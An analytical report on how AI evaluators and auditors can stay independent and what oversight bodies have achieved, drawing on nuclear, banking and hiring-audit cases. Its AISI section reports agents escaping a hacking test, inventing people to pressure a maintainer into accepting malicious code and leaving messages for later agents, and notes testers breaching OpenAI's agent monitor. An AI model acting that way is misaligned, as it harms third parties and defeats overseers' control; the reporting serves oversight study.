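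The NRC has several rules to stop these inspectors from becoming too friendly with plant staff. A posting normally lasts no more than seven years, up from an earlier limit of five. Inspectors may not own shares in companies on a list of nuclear businesses. Under agency guidance, they should also limit social contact with plant staff, though some contact is unavoidable in a small town where their children may attend the same school. Specialists from regional offices also inspect the plant, so the NRC doesn't rely only on its resident inspectors.

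These protections did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only about a centimetre of inner lining to hold back the pressure. NRC staff had known about symptoms such as rust particles that kept clogging filters, but did not recognise what they meant. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, concluded in 2004 that the NRC had inspected less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer.

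A shorter posting probably wouldn't have solved this problem. The inspectors needed to know more about corrosion, and the agency needed to rely less on the owner's reputation. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake at Larkfield by treating odd log entries as harmless because the company has a good safety record.

There is little direct evidence on whether nuclear inspectors become lenient during long postings, but studies of other industries suggest that familiarity does some harm. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah reported in 2017 that inspections of medical-device factories predicted later product recalls less well when the same investigator kept returning. A study of audits of Western brands' suppliers also suggested that using the same auditor again does some harm, though the effect was small. Neither study assigned inspectors at random.

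Familiarity may also develop faster than any rotation rule allows for. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of large banks, where some examiners worked on site. One interviewee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks. If that is typical, a seven-year limit comes much too late, and the overseer needs a second team that doesn't sit with the company's staff.

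Embedded AI evaluators lack some of the nuclear inspectors' advantages. They mostly work for private organisations, and they enter by invitation instead of by law. They may also have known the developer's staff for years before the posting, and limiting its length can't undo those ties. An oversight body can't sensibly forbid friendships in a field this small, but it can ask evaluators to disclose partners, housemates and close relatives at the companies they examine, and assign someone else where necessary.

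A posting of one or two years would probably suit AI better than seven. Evaluators need a few months to learn a developer's systems, and the systems change so quickly that knowledge from several years ago is of little use. Replacing half the team at a time would preserve what the earlier evaluators learned.

### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy deals with some kinds of closeness and leaves others in place.

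| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Effect on the pool of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning developers' shares | Direct financial interest | Friendships, shared beliefs, hopes of a job | Moderate, or small if people can sell first |
| Cooling-off period before or after the job | Loyalty to an old employer; favours for a new one | Shared beliefs | Large if it covers every developer |
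| Rotation | Familiarity with one company | Beliefs common across the field | Small if evaluators can move between companies |
| Mixed panels | Shared blind spots | Members' own conflicts | None; may bring in new people |
| Protection for uninvited researchers | Developers' control over who tests | Lack of access to internal systems | Widens it |

Broad cooling-off periods can exclude more candidates than share bans or narrower cooling-off periods. Suppose 100 people could lead an audit of Larkfield, a hypothetical frontier developer. Forty of them left a frontier developer within the past three years, and 30 of those 40 still own shares in one. Another five own shares but haven't worked for a developer recently. A ban on owning shares would exclude 35 people, or perhaps only ten if the other 25 agreed to sell. A three-year cooling-off period covering all frontier developers would exclude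 40, and they could do nothing to shorten the wait. If the period covered only former Larkfield employees, and the 40 had come in roughly equal numbers from Larkfield and five other developers, it would exclude about seven.

The narrow rule seems better for most evaluators. It still lets in people who recently worked for Larkfield's rivals and might want to find fault with it, but other evaluators can check their work. Making people sell their shares is easier for governments than for private auditors. American officials who have to sell an investment to avoid a conflict can often postpone the tax on their gains, and lawmakers could extend this tax deferral to auditors. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell, so the rule would need to give people time to sell them.

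Making overseers wait before they can work in the industry discourages them from doing favours for a future employer, but it may also discourage people from applying to be overseers. American law bars senior examiners of a particular bank from working there for one year after they leave the regulator. A similar rule for embedded evaluators would bar them only from the company they had just examined, a small restriction compared with a ban on the whole industry.

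Mixed panels can reduce shared blind spots without excluding anyone. The EU has an Advisory Forum alongside its scientific panel. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the forum has a co-chair for commercial members, from a Portuguese data company, and one for non-commercial members, from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch. Such a forum can point out that the scientists are ignoring a risk. It shouldn't decide whether Larkfield's filter works, because members with a commercial interest would then be judging the evidence.

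Uninvited researchers depend least on a developer's goodwill, but the developer can still obstruct them. Its terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, and it can close their accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, saying that their method of collecting data broke its privacy rules. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith.

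A company's promise to protect good-faith research is useful, but the company can withdraw it or define good faith narrowly. Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for discrimination instead of security flaws. A statute could protect both kinds of research if researchers avoid harming users, report dangerous flaws to the developer first and keep weapons instructions secret.

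Protection that depends on what people do with a flaw, not on their job title, would give little cover to attackers who call themselves researchers and use the flaw to steal data. It would also protect a graduate student with no connection to donors or developers. Uninvited researchers usually can't see logs or internal models, so they can't replace embedded evaluators. But if an evaluator inside Larkfield reports that the filter is strong and an uninvited researcher then defeats it in an afternoon, the public will find out.

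## What have AI oversight and audit bodies achieved so far?

An overseer can have skilled staff, good access and no conflicts of interest, and still achieve nothing. Outsiders can judge an inspection's results by asking whether the inspectors found something the company had not reported, whether they could say so publicly, and whether anyone acted on the finding.

Suppose an evaluator inside Larkfield discovers that the weapons filter was off for two weeks. If Larkfield had already announced this, the evaluator has only confirmed it. If the evaluator can't publish the finding, the public has to hope that Larkfield's managers will deal with it. If the evaluator publishes it but Larkfield runs the filter as before, the same thing could happen again.

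### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. If a company's models help build their successors, its technology may advance faster than its precautions, and outsiders who see only released models will find out late.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It could afford to refuse a fee because, by its own account, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The team did not ask to try the unreleased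 models, Brinsa reports, and Anthropic could decline any request.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

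| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores that include other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only error in each model's score, and not, for example, the choice of models. METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

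METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying the best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster. METR sensibly gave these polls little weight, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait weeks for a training run to finish.

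The assessment did tell the public something Anthropic had left out. By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version of the August risk report implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was still below two was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on whether AI might soon improve itself, adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, though the scores of unreleased models make that hard to defend. Anthropic already had all this information, so METR's contribution was to analyse it independently and publish the conclusion.

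METR could not publish most of its best evidence, which weakens its forecast more than its estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on this point. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

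Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. Before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This was a loss because outsiders have almost no other way to verify what a company spends on safety, although METR was free to report that the check had been dropped.

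Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a badge and a desk would go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The team still published criticism of its host, which is some evidence against Chiodo's prediction, but METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

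On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR had thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the current threshold looked crossed too. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion but based it on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

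The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused this change, and only Anthropic's internal records could show whether it did. Anthropic's published estimates were already rising. Mowshowitz notes that in September the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A company selling shares also has a legal duty not to mislead investors, so Anthropic's lawyers might have insisted on the statement whatever METR wrote. On the other hand, METR had spent eleven weeks asking Anthropic's staff about this question, which could have influenced them well before anything became public.

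In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before it automated research fully. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had changed its threshold for automated research by August. The change may have been a response to METR, but a company that writes its own threshold can also change it for other reasons. Anyone who reads that a threshold "was met" should therefore check which version the company means.

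METR's narrower work has had clearer results. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified the repairs. A vulnerability is much easier to follow up than an estimate of research speed, since the same two people could return for a few days and repeat their attacks.

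### The British institute's own accident

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost control of a test that used simulated computer networks to measure how well AI agents could hack. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but accepts that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding.

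AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters to see the most the models could do. It stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task legitimately.

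AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to reconsider. According to its list of publications, in April an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is far less serious than attacking a stranger, but it was a warning that agents may not stay within the limits their testers intend.

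AISI responded well, although its response would have done little to help the maintainer if the malicious code had got through. It published an account within a week, when calling the episode a technical fault would have been much less embarrassing. It no longer allows internet access by default, and it is adding live monitoring. It also created a new test based on the accident, and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

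Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. But one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The runs were therefore not independent, and 21 per cent is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere.

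AISI and Anthropic each investigated further and published their results on the same day in October. AISI (2026) replayed the test in simulations to learn why the model had ignored the limits of its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

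AISI and Anthropic both investigated, and AISI had an interest in finding the model at fault, while Anthropic had an interest in faulting the test. Two inquiries by investigators with opposed interests are more useful than one, because each can expose what the other leaves out. But AISI and Anthropic probably both wanted to keep working together, so neither had much reason to ask whether a government institute should run such tests with the safeguards off.

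In August AISI said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. METR has the necessary skills, but on its website it describes AISI as a partner and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models. METR has also had security problems of its own. In August it announced that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

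Aviation has a better arrangement. In the 1970s the US Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation, because the board sometimes has to investigate whether the department's own aviation regulator contributed to a crash. The board investigates and publishes recommendations, but it can't punish anyone. Britain could give AI incidents to an investigator who reports to Parliament instead of to AISI's minister. A permanent staff would have too little to do if there were only one or two incidents a year. A small office with a legal right to AISI's records could borrow experts from a foreign institute when needed, much as nuclear regulators invite foreign colleagues to review their work.

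### The EU's first requests

Unlike METR and AISI, the EU's AI Office can compel companies to answer, but it has had that power only since August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative with developers until then. In the requests, the Office assumes that companies have now worked out which duties apply to them, prepared their documents, and either signed the EU's Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

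The Office has finally appointed a lead scientific adviser. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models. These channels may matter more than the requests, since a company can answer every question accurately and still leave out something the Office didn't think to ask about.

The public has not seen the answers to the requests, so it can't judge whether the Office has learned anything new. The requests may still have done some good. If Larkfield has to describe its monthly filter tests to an official who can fine it for a misleading answer, someone there will probably check that the tests took place.

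The Office next asked about AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The companies had disclosed these incidents themselves, so the EU did not discover them. An investigation could still establish whether there were others and whether the companies' accounts left anything out. Opening one would not mean that the Commission had found either company broke the law.

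Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, The Next Web reported in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and these agents escaped during internal tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not fine OpenAI over an unreleased agent that broke into another company's computers, though it could fine OpenAI over the paperwork for a released chatbot.

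The Commission could reply in several ways. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the companies could say they never intended their agents to reach the real world. A passage in the Act's introduction, which guides judges but does not bind them, suggests that even a model used only inside a company can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both signed the Code of Practice, which covers risks throughout a model's development. The research argument seems strongest for a prototype that never led to a product, and weakest where the agent ran on a model the company was already selling. A court may have to decide, which could take years.

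### New York City's hiring law

New York City has one of the longest records of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, dividing the rate at which the tool selects members of that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law does not require an employer with a low ratio to stop using the tool.

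In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if it replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The 18 reports would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but only 9 per cent if 200 did. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, or perhaps because employers with worse results concluded that the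 law didn't apply to them.

For a related study, Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors struggled to get data from the companies and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Industry lobbying had also helped narrow the definition of a covered tool.

In December 2025, the New York state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so few are likely to complain. Complaining was also difficult. The city's hotline operators misdirected three-quarters of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff.

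The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Since the companies were the same, most of the difference must come from how each team looked and what it counted. The comptroller's cases were unproven, but even if half were not violations, the department would have missed most of the rest. The department's staff lacked technical expertise and had not consulted the city's technology office.

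The comptroller's review was therefore more successful than the audits it was about. It found and published something the city had missed, and the department accepted many of its recommendations. The comptroller had a legal right to the department's records, so it did not need the department's goodwill. Comparing two sets of inspections also takes much less technical skill than testing a hiring tool.

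### Michigan's unemployment system

Legal authority is not enough if the organisation under audit doesn't control its own data. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without any human review. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 fully automated accusations and found that 93 per cent were wrong. People who had done nothing dishonest faced penalties of up to four times the benefits they had received, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds.

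Nel Escher, Nikola Banovic and Ben Green studied the case in 2026. The state's auditor general did not need to please the agency and could publish any of the office's findings, but had too little reliable data because the agency relied on an outside developer for its records, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

Claimants, their lawyers and journalists did much of the work of exposing the errors, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Courts can force an agency to act when an auditor can't, but this settlement came seven years after the automated accusations had stopped. When a government buys such a system, it could avoid part of the problem with a contract that lets public auditors get records directly from the supplier.

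### Gaps in the record

These cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that overseers more often publicise or confirm a problem than discover it.

| Case | Who decided to hold the review | Who knew about the problem first |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic, by inviting METR | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | OpenAI, by letting the testers in | The testers |
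| British testing accident | AISI | AISI's security team |
| Escaped agents | European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| New York's hiring law | State comptroller | The comptroller's auditors, after researchers had found few published audits |
| Michigan's fraud accusations | State auditor general | The people accused |

This may be unfair to overseers, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence. Suppose Larkfield expects METR to visit next month, tests its filter in advance and repairs a serious fault. METR then finds nothing wrong, even though the prospect of its visit made the public safer. A careless evaluator would have issued the same clean report with the fault still in place.

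Larkfield's repair records could help distinguish these possibilities. If its engineers usually fix four faults a month but fix 15 in the month before each visit, the visits are probably having an effect. They may also be encouraging Larkfield to put off repairs until an evaluator is due, which unannounced visits would discourage. Evaluators could ask for these records routinely. Even then, it would be hard to know what Larkfield would have repaired without the visits, because there is no identical, uninspected company to compare it with.

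Companies also decided whether many of the reviews took place. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations of frontier developers usually happen when the developer volunteers or pays, and that the developer then controls the terms. METR's website lists at least seven pieces of work from 2026 on Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring, and at least three on OpenAI's. Elon Musk's xAI is not among the companies METR names as partners in its trial risk assessments. Anthropic may therefore have drawn more published criticism than the other two because it was the most willing to let METR examine its work, rather than because it was the most dangerous.

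Some reviews may also never be published. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto can hide critical reviews unless evaluators announce each review before starting it. Silent withdrawals could have hidden bad results in the same way in METR's pilot with four companies.
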